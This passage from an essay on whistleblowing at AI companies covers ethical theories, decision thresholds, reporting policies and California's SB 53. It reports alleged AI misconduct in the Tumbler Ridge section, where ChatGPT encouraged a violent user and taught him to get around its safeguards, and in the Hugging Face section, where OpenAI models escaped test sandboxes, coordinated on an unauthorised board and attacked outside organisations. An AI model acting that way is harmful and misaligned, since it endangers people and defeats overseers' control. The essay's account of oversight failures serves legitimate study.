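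She also doesn't meet the fourth condition. Her 22 conversations would not convince an impartial observer that the update caused anything, though they might well convince one that the company should run the comparison. The product team's data could show whether the update was the cause, but she can't get it. Oddly, this means a company can prevent its employees from ever having a duty to go public by keeping the data from them. It can't take away their permission to go public in the same way, which is another reason to treat permission and duty separately.

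### Davis's objections and the complicity theory

The philosopher Michael Davis thought this approach fitted real whistleblowers badly. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he described "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule". Kline's *On complicity theory* (2006) lists the objections as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure.

De George's duty rests on the idea that people should prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice. The burden objection is that whistleblowers often lose their jobs and friendships, so on this view few of them would ever have had a duty to report. The objection about missing harm is that many whistleblowers expose a wrong, such as a deception, without being able to prevent any injury. Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, who testified to the Challenger commission after the crew had died. The last objection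 is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm, although De George requires good reason to expect that they will.

Davis proposed that the point of whistleblowing is to stop being complicit in wrongdoing. On this complicity theory, an employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for an organisation she joined voluntarily, believes the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and believes her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. She does not need to expect to prevent anything.

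Kline replies that the objections come from misunderstanding the older theory or misreading cases such as Challenger and the Ford Pinto. The burden objection does look weaker once permission is separated from duty. De George's fifth condition already limits the duty to cases where the burden is reasonable, so someone who faces ruin may speak but need not, and a whistleblower who speaks anyway has done more than morality required. Kline's main complaint is that Davis's own theory cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though a company can lose its reputation and its workers their jobs after a disclosure. If whistleblowing were mainly a way for employees to avoid complicity, the rest of us would have much less reason to protect it.

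Unlike De George's account, the complicity theory explains why Ines has a stronger reason to act than a colleague in billing who has seen the same chart. She maintains the memory feature, so her own work may be part of what is hurting people. She is still less responsible than the executives who chose to release the update. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, an article about public officials, makes a similar point, that responsibility within a hierarchy varies with a person's power to stop an unjust practice.

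But it is not clear that the company has done anything wrong yet. If it tested the update reasonably and released it in good faith, any harm so far is a mistake. Wrongdoing would be much clearer if managers knew about the pattern, could run the comparison in an afternoon, and refused because they did not want to know the answer. The complicity theory therefore offers Ines little guidance until somebody has refused her. It is also a poor guide for someone mainly worried about the users, because she could end her complicity by moving to another team, which would do nothing for them.

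Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, describe two broader views and argue for using them together. In one, whistleblowing is an extraordinary act of individual conscience, which fits a call to a newspaper. In the other, it is an ordinary duty that helps an organisation correct itself, which fits Ines's question to the safety team. None of these accounts, however, gives her a way to decide whether 24% is enough.

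### A threshold for acting

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, can supply a number. Let p be the probability that the harm is real. Let B be the expected benefit of acting if it is real, after subtracting what the action itself costs, and let C be the cost of a false alarm. Acting brings a benefit of B with probability p and a loss of C with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is pB − (1 − p)C. If doing nothing counts as zero, acting is better when

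pB > (1 − p)C.

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that taking the update away would prevent 300 severe breakdowns if the suspicion is right, and that someone values preventing each one at $500,000. B is then $150 million. The threshold depends on which action is under discussion:

| Action | B | C | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
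| Restore the old version for flagged accounts only | $100m | $1m | 1% |
| Pause the update for everyone | $150m | $10m | 6% |
| Go public, if this is certain to get the update withdrawn | $150m | $200m | 57% |
| Go public, if this has an even chance of getting it withdrawn | $75m | $200m | 73% |

B is smaller in the top row because the detector misses some people in crisis. If the probability is 24%, the company should pause the update, but Ines should not go to the press. The last row expresses De George's fifth condition in numbers, since a disclosure that may not work needs stronger evidence to justify it.

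If a colleague's blind reading raised her estimate to 56%, she would be just short of the 57% needed for a disclosure, but that difference is too small to base a decision on. If the product team's comparison found no effect and her estimate fell to 7%, a pause would still be narrowly justified under the formula. A company that always paused at 7% would do so needlessly in 93 cases out of 100. By these numbers it would still come out ahead, because the seven real cases would save $1,050 million and the 93 false alarms would cost $930 million. But after the first dozen needless pauses, people would probably stop taking the warnings seriously, and the cost of a needless pause, C, would no longer be $10 million.

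### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up costs without regard to who bears them. Suppose that pressing for the pause costs Ines $500,000 in pay and equity, whether or not she is right. Including this loss raises the threshold only from 6.3% to 6.6%, but the money may be most of what she owns. An employee can therefore accept every number in the table and still decide to keep quiet. Legal protection exists partly to close this gap between the employee's interests and everyone's combined interests.

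The dollar values also hide moral disagreements that more data will not settle. Someone who values preventing a breakdown at $100,000 rather than $500,000 gets a B of $30 million and a threshold of 25% for the pause, just above Ines's estimate. Someone else may think that lost revenue shouldn't count against serious injury. If $150 million of the $200 million cost of going public is lost revenue, leaving it out lowers the threshold for going public from 57% to 25%.

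People can also misjudge p. Suppose the update is harmless, 50 employees have seen the same chart, and each independently has a 5% chance of misreading it badly enough to call a journalist. The chance that at least one calls is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. When anyone can act alone, the person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the danger. Ines should find out what her colleagues made of the same data before she goes public. Their silence is only weak evidence that she is wrong, because they may be afraid for their jobs. Managers whose bonuses depend on the launch can underestimate the danger.

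The formula compares acting now with never acting, but Ines can also wait for information. Suppose that B shrinks by $5 million for every week of delay. At 24%, pausing now is worth 0.24 × $150 million minus 0.76 × $10 million, or about $28 million. Now suppose that the product team runs the comparison first, that this takes two weeks and always gives the right answer, and that the company pauses only if the harm is real. Waiting is then worth 0.24 × $140 million, or about $34 million, which is more than pausing now because the company avoids a needless pause. Waiting remains better for up to about six weeks, after which the extra harm outweighs the saving. If the comparison might give the wrong answer, the longest justified wait is shorter.

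If nobody is running the comparison, each week of waiting adds $1.2 million in expected harm and produces no new evidence. Waiting for more evidence makes sense when someone can say what the evidence is, who is collecting it and when it will arrive. Ines can write today, ask for the comparison within two weeks, and say beforehand which result would satisfy her and which would make her ask for a pause.

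### An experiment on protecting unproven reports

If companies and legislators make it safe to report on a belief alone, they may get more real warnings, or so many unfounded ones that investigators stop paying attention. This is hard to study in real firms because researchers can't see undetected wrongdoing. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, studied it in a laboratory with 648 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg.

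In each of 30 rounds, the economists put participants into groups of four, with an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could break a rule, gaining 50 points at the bystander's expense but losing 60 if caught. The employee saw whether the employer broke the rule and chose whether to report. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report, and could pay for an investigation that always revealed the truth. The employer could then dismiss the employee, unless the employee had protection. About half the employees were less productive than a replacement would be, so their employers wanted to dismiss them anyway. These employees had a reason to report an innocent employer if that would protect their jobs.

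The four main versions differed in how an employee obtained protection. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider called the second and third "belief-based" and the fourth "fact-based" in an earlier version of the paper, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017). In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the less productive employees.

| | No protection | For any report | For any report that led to an investigation | Only if the investigation found wrongdoing |
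|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported when the employer had broken the rule | 76% / 64% | 97% / 89% | 90% / 81% | 92% / 80% |
| Reported when the employer had not | 23% / 14% | 81% / 38% | 72% / 27% | 19% / 5% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Share of reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

Protecting every report brought in more true reports but far more unfounded ones. Prosecutors became less willing to investigate, and they missed 38% of wrongdoing, compared with 29% when there was no protection. Some employees made unfounded reports that they probably didn't need to make to keep their jobs. Employers almost never dismissed productive employees who kept quiet, yet of the 44 participants who had been productive employees of an innocent employer, ten reported every time they were in that position. The economists found that these ten were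 more averse to risk than those who never reported.

Protection for any report did not deter wrongdoing in these rounds. Employers with less productive staff broke the rule 39% of the time with protection and 38% without it. Those with more productive staff broke it 56% of the time with protection and 42% without it, though this difference was not statistically significant. In a variant where employers gained nothing by replacing their weaker staff, protection mildly deterred wrongdoing. The rate among employers with less productive staff fell from 50% to 32%.

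Fact-based protection kept the true reports and removed most of the unfounded ones, and employers broke the rule less often than under the belief-based version that required an investigation. In 2017 the economists concluded that fact-based protection gave better results, but they were more cautious in 2020 because prosecutors had not responded as expected. A larger share of reports was true under fact-based protection than without protection, yet prosecutors investigated 79% of them, compared with 93% without protection. Unfounded reports therefore cannot fully explain the drop. The economists suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative reports are once reporters have protection.

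The results apply only loosely to someone like Ines. The employees in the laboratory knew whether the employer had broken the rule, so an unfounded report was a lie, whereas Ines might be honestly mistaken. This also made the fact-based rule seem less of a deterrent than it would be in practice. An employee who knows the truth loses little under such a rule, but at 24% Ines would expect to be left without protection about three times in four, and would have good reason to keep quiet. The laboratory reports also all looked the same, while Ines can attach her conversations and let an investigator judge them. Mechtenberg and colleagues add that real employees often face consequences for unfounded claims, so such claims are probably rarer at work than in the laboratory.

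### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

In June 2025, OpenAI staff debated whether to alert the police about the future Tumbler Ridge shooter. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Some employees saw a possible real-world threat, while others doubted that the messages met the legal and internal standards for a referral.

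OpenAI also says it considered a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company had identified the suspect's account for "furtherance of violent activities". According to The Republic, OpenAI's threshold for a referral required a credible and imminent risk, and the company found no credible or imminent planning, so it banned the account instead of alerting the RCMP. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

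The argument for a high threshold for reporting users to the police is serious. OpenAI says it has to weigh possible violence against users' privacy and the distress that police contact can cause when there is no strong evidence of an immediate threat. ChatGPT's scale makes this harder. Suppose that one in 100,000 of its 800 million weekly users writes something violent enough to worry a reviewer, and that one in 10,000 of those people would go on to attack somebody. If OpenAI reported them all, it would send the police 8,000 names a week, and on average fewer than one would be a future attacker's. The rest would include novelists, angry teenagers and people frightened by their own thoughts. Armed officers would go to some of their homes, and others would learn not to tell anyone what they were thinking.

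The two sides would have to disagree about the values in the threshold formula. If preventing an attack like this one is worth 10,000 times the harm of a needless report, a report makes sense at a probability of about one in 10,000, far below what most people would call credible and imminent. But B must be multiplied by the chance that the police could have stopped the attack. Financial Express reports that officers had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. If a further warning had only a one in ten chance of preventing the attack, the threshold would rise to about one in 1,000. That is still low, but these ratios are guesses, and someone who puts more weight on privacy will get a much higher threshold.

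The requirement that harm be "imminent" is probably the weakest part of OpenAI's test. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so the company may have been right in June that nothing was imminent and still have missed a real danger. The ban was also less effective than it must have looked, because the shooter evaded it with a second account. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered that account only after the RCMP had named the shooter, and then passed it to the police.

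On 26 February OpenAI announced several "immediate steps". *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, said the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found it today. This lower threshold suggests that OpenAI now considers the old one too high, but it does not prove that the original decision was unreasonable. To judge the new threshold, one would want to know how many other accounts from June 2025 OpenAI would have referred to the police under it. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a further complaint that promised safety reforms never came.

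Since September, the argument has widened from what OpenAI knew about the user to what ChatGPT wrote back. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes alleged exchanges in which the chatbot wrote vividly about the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* that the journalist who revealed some of the conversations found that ChatGPT had also taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. Follman (2026) quotes the chatbot's advice, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it," in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*.

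If the reviewers saw replies like these in June 2025, they had a product fault to report as well as a dangerous user. Engineers could have worked on the fault without giving anyone's name to the police, so the privacy argument for a high threshold would not have applied to reporting the fault.

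## Reporting inside the company

Ines has good reason to write now, because the product team can run the comparison and she can't. Her readers will be busy, and some will have dealt with false alarms before. They can dismiss a vague or exaggerated concern, so it matters a lot how she words hers and whom she sends it to.

### Writing down an unproven concern

A good memo keeps what she saw apart from what she makes of it. It also covers what she doesn't know, the best innocent explanation, the test that would settle the question, a modest step to take in the meantime, and a date for a reply. All of this fits on a page:

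> To: my manager; the head of safety
>
> Date: 1 June
>
> Subject: Crisis flags are up since the memory update. Can we run a comparison by 15 June?
>
> In the six weeks after we released the memory update, the number of accounts our detector flags each week for possible psychosis or mania rose from about 16,000 to about 20,000. I read 60 of the flagged conversations. In 22 of them, the chatbot went along with a belief that sounded delusional, and the user came back over the following days more frightened and more certain of it.
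>
> I suspect the update makes some people's crises worse, but I can't show that. User growth explains only about 500 of the 4,000 extra flags. We recently adjusted the detector, but that doesn't explain the rest, because the new version flags slightly fewer accounts than the old one on the same conversations.
>
> I don't know what happened to these users after they closed the app. I have no access to conversations from before the update, so I can't tell whether 22 in 60 is unusual. I am not a clinician.
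>
> The best innocent explanation I can think of is that people who were already unwell are seeking out a chatbot that remembers them. In that case we are seeing more crises without causing them.
>
> The staged release lets us check. Among accounts opened before the release, what share did the detector flag each week with the update, and what share without it? Could a clinician also read 100 flagged conversations from each group, without knowing which is which? If the two rates are within 3% of each other and the clinician sees no difference, I'll drop this. If the rate is at least 10% higher with the update, or the clinician finds clearly more people getting worse, I'll ask for a pause.
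>
> Until we know, please restore the old version for flagged accounts and keep the logs from the release period. Could you tell me by 15 June what you found or, if nobody is going to look, why not?

Ines puts a specific request in the subject line, so someone who reads only that still knows what she wants. She asks for a clinician because the counts alone could be misleading. If the longer memory only makes unwell people chat more often, the detector has more chances to flag them, and the rate rises even though nobody is getting sicker.

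Ines commits to the 3% and 10% figures before she sees any data, because afterwards she might read almost any result as confirmation. If the first stage of the release reached a million users, the detector would normally flag about 1,650 of them a week, and chance alone would rarely shift that number by more than 5%. If the company did not choose those users at random, the product team should compare how much each group's rate changed over the same weeks.

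If she lists the gaps in her evidence, a manager who would rather do nothing can quote them back at her. But the company could fill most of those gaps, so quoting them mainly draws attention to the test she is asking for. She leaves out her estimate of 24% because some readers would take it to mean that the update is probably fine. If somebody asks, she can give it as a guess.

She should also leave out users' names, guesses about anyone's motives, and words such as "cover-up". If she thinks the company is breaking a law, she should say so plainly and give the facts, because her legal protection may depend on it.

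### Notes, copies and company lawyers

Ines should send the memo from her work account and keep it there. After each conversation about it, she can send a short email such as "Thanks for talking today. As I understand it, you'll ask the product team by Friday." This lets the other person correct her and leaves a dated record that both have seen. At home she can keep her contract, her equity agreement, any performance reviews the company has given her, and a diary of who said what and when, as long as the diary contains no user data or technical secrets. For any other document, she can note the title, date and location so that an investigator or a court knows what to ask for.

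People copy files because they reasonably fear losing them. A company that dismisses Ines will cut off her access the same day, and it may delete old logs on a schedule. But copying is risky. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) gives taking company documents outside its IT system as an example of theft, "unless protected by law". It also lists using non-approved communication channels as misconduct, so moving a worried team's discussion to a private messaging app could get people into trouble. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still prohibit except in legally protected disclosures.

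An employee will find it hard to judge alone how far the law protects copying documents. American courts have ruled differently depending on how the employee obtained the documents, whether they took more than they needed, and who they gave the documents to.

AI companies have reason to watch for employees copying files. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a former Google employee whom a jury convicted in January of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology for China. It also covers the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Security staff who see an employee move 400 files to a private drive can't tell whether the employee is a spy or a whistleblower, and are likely to assume the employee is a spy.

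A company lawyer may want to talk to Ines. The lawyer represents the company, not her, but may still be friendly and sincerely want the problem fixed, since a company that knew of a danger and did nothing is in a worse position later. In the United States, the company also normally controls the confidentiality of the conversation, so it can decide to hand over what Ines said or keep it out of a later lawsuit. American lawyers usually explain this at the start of an interview in an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case.

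AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, as saying that company lawyers don't have to pass a complaint on to the government. AIWI also points out that OpenAI does not promise anywhere that it won't use legal privilege to withhold discussions of a report. Ines should answer truthfully, ask at the start whom the lawyer represents, and not treat what the lawyer says as legal advice to her.

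### Choosing whom to tell

For most safety concerns, an ordinary working conversation is the best place to start. OpenAI recommends starting there because judging such concerns takes a lot of context, and it expects managers to pass them on promptly. But a manager whose bonus depends on the update may pass on a weaker version, such as "some noise in the flags, we're looking into it". Ines therefore sends her concern, in her own words, to her manager and the head of safety at the same time, so that neither can quietly stop or soften it.

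A safety team is more likely to understand the evidence and to know who has the missing data, but it may not have the power to pause anything. It may also be reorganised. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This could bring the work closer to the people who build the models, but an employee who had written to the team in July would have had to find out who was now responsible for answering.

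Using the company's own term for the problem can help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its published rules for severe risks, lists employee escalation as one way the company detects a possible "AI safety incident". Staff then assess whether it qualifies and how severe it is, notify the right teams and look for the cause. An employee who reports a possible incident under the framework is asking for these steps, but a vague message such as "I'm a bit worried about the new model" may not prompt them.

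Compliance staff usually know less about the technology but have less stake in the launch, and they can keep track of whether anyone has replied. They are a sensible next step if 15 June passes without an answer. Ines should forward the original memo and add a line on when she sent it and what happened. She shouldn't rewrite it to sound more alarming, because her evidence has not changed.

An anonymous hotline protects people who have reason to fear their own managers. OpenAI says it can't access metadata that might identify callers to its hotline, the Integrity Line, and can exchange messages with them without learning who they are. But the content of a report can still reveal who wrote it. Only a few people at Ines's company both read flagged conversations and work on the memory feature, so including "22 of 60" would effectively identify her. Leaving out such details would make her safer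 but weaken her report, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. She also has to choose anonymity before she tells anyone, because a hotline can't hide her identity if her manager already has her memo.

Colleagues can instead write together, which makes it harder to single out one person or to dismiss the concern as one engineer's misreading. But the wording tends to shift towards whatever everyone will sign, and a letter with twenty signatures is more likely to leak. The open letter of June 2024, a public version of this approach, asked for general commitments, so OpenAI could reply in general terms. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company agreed rigorous debate was crucial. A joint memo that asks for a specific comparison by a set date is harder to answer in general terms.

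Some employees can refuse to sign off on a release. This is the most forceful option when the company needs their signature, but it loses most of its force once somebody else can sign. The Challenger engineers' objection, for example, worked until their own managers overruled it.

Legal and company protection for refusing may also be narrower than people expect. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation for "refusing to participate in misconduct", but a sincere disagreement about whether a model is safe enough isn't misconduct under the policy's definitions. An engineer in doubt can sign off on only what she has checked and state in writing what she hasn't. Ines can't refuse to approve an update that is already out, but she may get the chance to refuse the next version of the memory feature.

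### OpenAI's two kinds of report

OpenAI's policy of 12 January 2026 divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. The company handles them quite differently:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society |
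| What reviewers try to find out | Whether somebody broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
| First reply | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No stated time |
| Further news | Normally an update within 30 days of the report | Word when the review has ended, with no stated time |
| Formal investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible | No |

AIWI counts the deadlines of 2 business days and 30 days among the main improvements on OpenAI's earlier policy, but OpenAI sets them out only for misconduct. An employee who suspects that a model is dangerous but can't point to a broken rule has no written deadline to rely on, which is one more reason to put a date in the memo.

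The difference could also tempt people to overstate their case. Suppose an OpenAI employee finds that her team skipped a test required by the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks. Reporting this would raise an AI safety concern, but if she adds that the team did it on purpose, she is alleging misconduct and can expect a reply within two days. She probably has much better evidence that nobody ran the test than of anyone's intentions. The omission might also break the law, because SB 53 penalises large developers for violating the framework it requires them to publish. OpenAI has named its Frontier Governance Framework as that document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, so she would need to check whether the test appears there too.

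In other respects the policy suits unproven concerns well. An employee acts in good faith if she reasonably believes that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", so she doesn't have to believe that the harm is real. The reviewers ask whether decision-makers had enough information, so Ines's strongest argument at OpenAI would be that nobody deciding about the update has seen the comparison. The policy would support her much less if she argued that a fully informed decision had been wrong. OpenAI asks staff to accept that disagreement alone "does not mean something has gone wrong." A company needs some limit like this because it can't reopen every decision that somebody dislikes, but the limit leaves OpenAI to judge whether its own discussion was good enough.

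The Compliance team coordinates the review with subject experts. The team may conclude that the right people have already considered the matter, or escalate it to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) had told staff to go to their manager, HR, Legal or the hotline. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published in December 2025, shortly before the revision, criticised OpenAI for running its channels through the same legal team that would defend the company. Making Compliance the coordinator partly addresses that criticism.

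AIWI calls the new policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly followed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. Its remaining criticisms are fairly serious:

- Employees can't tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives.
- The policy gives them no way to appeal or to take a rejected concern directly to the board's committee.
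- OpenAI promises to ask for consent before revealing a reporter's identity only in the appendix for the European Union.
- The promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable beyond what statutes already require.
- OpenAI commits to no public figures on how many people use the system or what happens to their reports.

OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun revising the policy before it received the recommendations, so AIWI's influence on the result is hard to judge. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may fill some of the remaining gaps in practice without writing this into the policy. But an employee deciding whether to trust the hotline can rely only on what OpenAI has written down and what colleagues tell her.

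### Anthropic and the companies that publish less

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains Anthropic's commitments on severe risks. Staff can report anonymously through software from an outside firm, NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer's conduct. The officer therefore doesn't judge complaints about himself, but a member of the company's leadership is still the first to read each report.

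Ines's concern would probably not fit this channel, because the scaling policy addresses catastrophes, and worsening individual mental health crises are a different kind of harm. Anthropic also describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. She could use the forum, but it is separate from the anonymous channel. Anthropic told AIWI that other policies cover legal violations and other misconduct, but those policies were not public in December 2025.

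A reporting channel defined by a company's rules changes whenever the company revises them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. An employee who remembers a commitment from 2025 should check that it is still in the policy before reporting a breach of it. If Anthropic has removed the commitment, she may have a good argument that removing it was wrong, but she no longer has a case of noncompliance.

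Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic committed to monitoring how well its policy works and to having insiders and outsiders review it. AIWI welcomed this as a first among leading AI companies, though it had no details of what Anthropic would measure.

The other large developers had published much less. In January 2026 AIWI found no published whistleblowing policy from xAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and it had earlier described what existed as fragments at best. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, xAI answered that it had a policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". This is a weak reason, since any staff policy, including those OpenAI and Anthropic have published, applies largely to the company's own employees. The November edition of the survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025) again recorded xAI's policy as private,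 while the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer.

Google, Meta and Microsoft have public codes of conduct with hotlines, as large listed companies generally do. Those codes were developed to deal with fraud, bribery and harassment, so someone reporting a concern about a model's behaviour has to guess who will read the report and whether they will understand it. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish policies for AI. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, said that an AI company he didn't name had sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get such policies published.

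Whether a company makes its reporting system public is weak evidence of the system's quality. But publication lets outsiders find errors, and OpenAI's policy looks better after a round of outside criticism than it did before.

### The channel that SB 53 requires

California no longer leaves all of this to the companies. Under SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, a large frontier developer must give certain employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's transparency rules. The company then has two further duties:

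- It must update the reporter every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
- At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

The monthly updates prevent a company from accepting a report and then telling the person who made it nothing more. Because of the quarterly reports, a single manager or lawyer can't lawfully keep a covered concern from all of the company's leaders. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the quarterly reports the most important feature because they let the board see how the reporting channel itself is working.

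These duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute considered OpenAI the only company publicly known to meet both tests, though others have very probably met them since. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have a right to use the channel for catastrophic risks, and nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read that description. The Institute thinks all employees can most likely use it to report violations of law. It also doubts that companies of this size will worry about California's fine of up to $10,000 for each breach of the state's whistleblower rules.

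Ines would get little from SB 53. She maintains a product feature, so she may not count as an employee responsible for critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk also has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident of a listed kind. Even if the update eventually contributed to 60 deaths, they would happen separately. The law fits a colleague who suspects that a model is escaping the company's control much better. Good faith is enough for that colleague to use the channel, but SB 53's protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause.

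In OpenAI's January policy, AIWI found no promise of monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, yearly notice to employees of their rights, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The policy does open the hotline to all staff, which goes further than the law requires. SB 53 applies even where the policy omits its requirements, so a covered employee who hears nothing for a month can cite the statute and ask for the update.

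### The emails before the Hugging Face attack

In 2026 two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about a danger they couldn't prove. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests meant to measure the models' capabilities and secure them. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

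In July, months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked organisations including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times, who had seen the messages, reported the exchange on 29 September. DT Next republished their article as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

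The emails were part of a longer dispute. Two employees told the Times that colleagues had raised concerns about test monitoring for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed these concerns and questions or acted on them too slowly. Three other people familiar with OpenAI's practices later told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers stress-test models, and that employees often modified them without anyone checking the changes. NDTV reports that these people were worried about outsiders getting in. Unchecked changes could plausibly also let a model out, but that was not the danger these people described.

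Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took security reports seriously, and had internal channels for safety issues. He said its security practices continued to evolve but that it recognised "a need to move faster". He added that OpenAI had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. A second spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. OpenAI also told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In the quoted replies, OpenAI does not dispute the emails or explain the executives' answer.

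#### What the outcome can and cannot prove

The attack shows that the danger was real, and the emails show that people able to act on it had heard about weak monitoring beforehand. This alone doesn't establish that the two employees were right and the executives reckless. But the emails matter for the lawsuit that California brought on 16 November, which alleges, according to the Los Angeles Times, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. They make it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody had thought of the problem.

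It is less clear whether the extra monitoring would have prevented the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It seems that closer monitoring could have caught so many agents posting there. But this would have helped only if somebody had read the alert in time and had the authority to stop the test. The article doesn't describe the employees' proposals in enough detail to tell whether that would have happened.

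As in the Tumbler Ridge case, we also can't judge from the outcome how strong the warning looked at the time. The executives may have received many security warnings that spring, most of them about problems that never occurred. The Times wrote about these emails after the attack, and very likely wouldn't have written about the two employees' worries if the test had gone smoothly.

The executives' reply is easier to judge because we don't need to know what happened next. According to the Times, they answered a question about danger by talking about the schedule. The schedule is a legitimate reason to avoid delay, since delay costs money and may help competitors, but it has no bearing on how likely an escape was or what it would do. A better answer might have been that the team had checked the monitoring and found it adequate, or that it would add one specific safeguard and run the riskiest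 tests last. The executives did reply, although the article's headline says that OpenAI ignored the employees. But they don't seem to have answered the question, and this would have been more obvious at the time if the employees had asked for a particular measure by a particular date.

The same article describes outsiders who had trouble reporting security flaws to OpenAI. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, said that his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's official programme for such reports. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its head of security, who were all responsive. When the security firm Hacktron demonstrated a way into OpenAI's systems in July, the head of security first called it "pretty sad" that the firm's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI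 paid them $6,500. OpenAI eventually dealt with both reports. Wardle's experience suggests that an employee whose formal report gets no answer should also look for an individual who understands it, while staying within the channels she is allowed to use.

Internal concerns did change a decision that September. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised. By then the company had already had a public disaster, and officials were asking questions. The request in the earlier emails, to give up some speed because of a danger that was still hypothetical, was much harder for executives to accept.

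### How well internal reporting works

Most people who eventually go to the authorities have tried their employer first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, pays awards to people whose information leads to large penalties. AIWI cites an SEC figure that 75% of the agency's successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally. James Ball, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes in Transformer that almost all of them had tried and failed to use an official channel before they went to the media.

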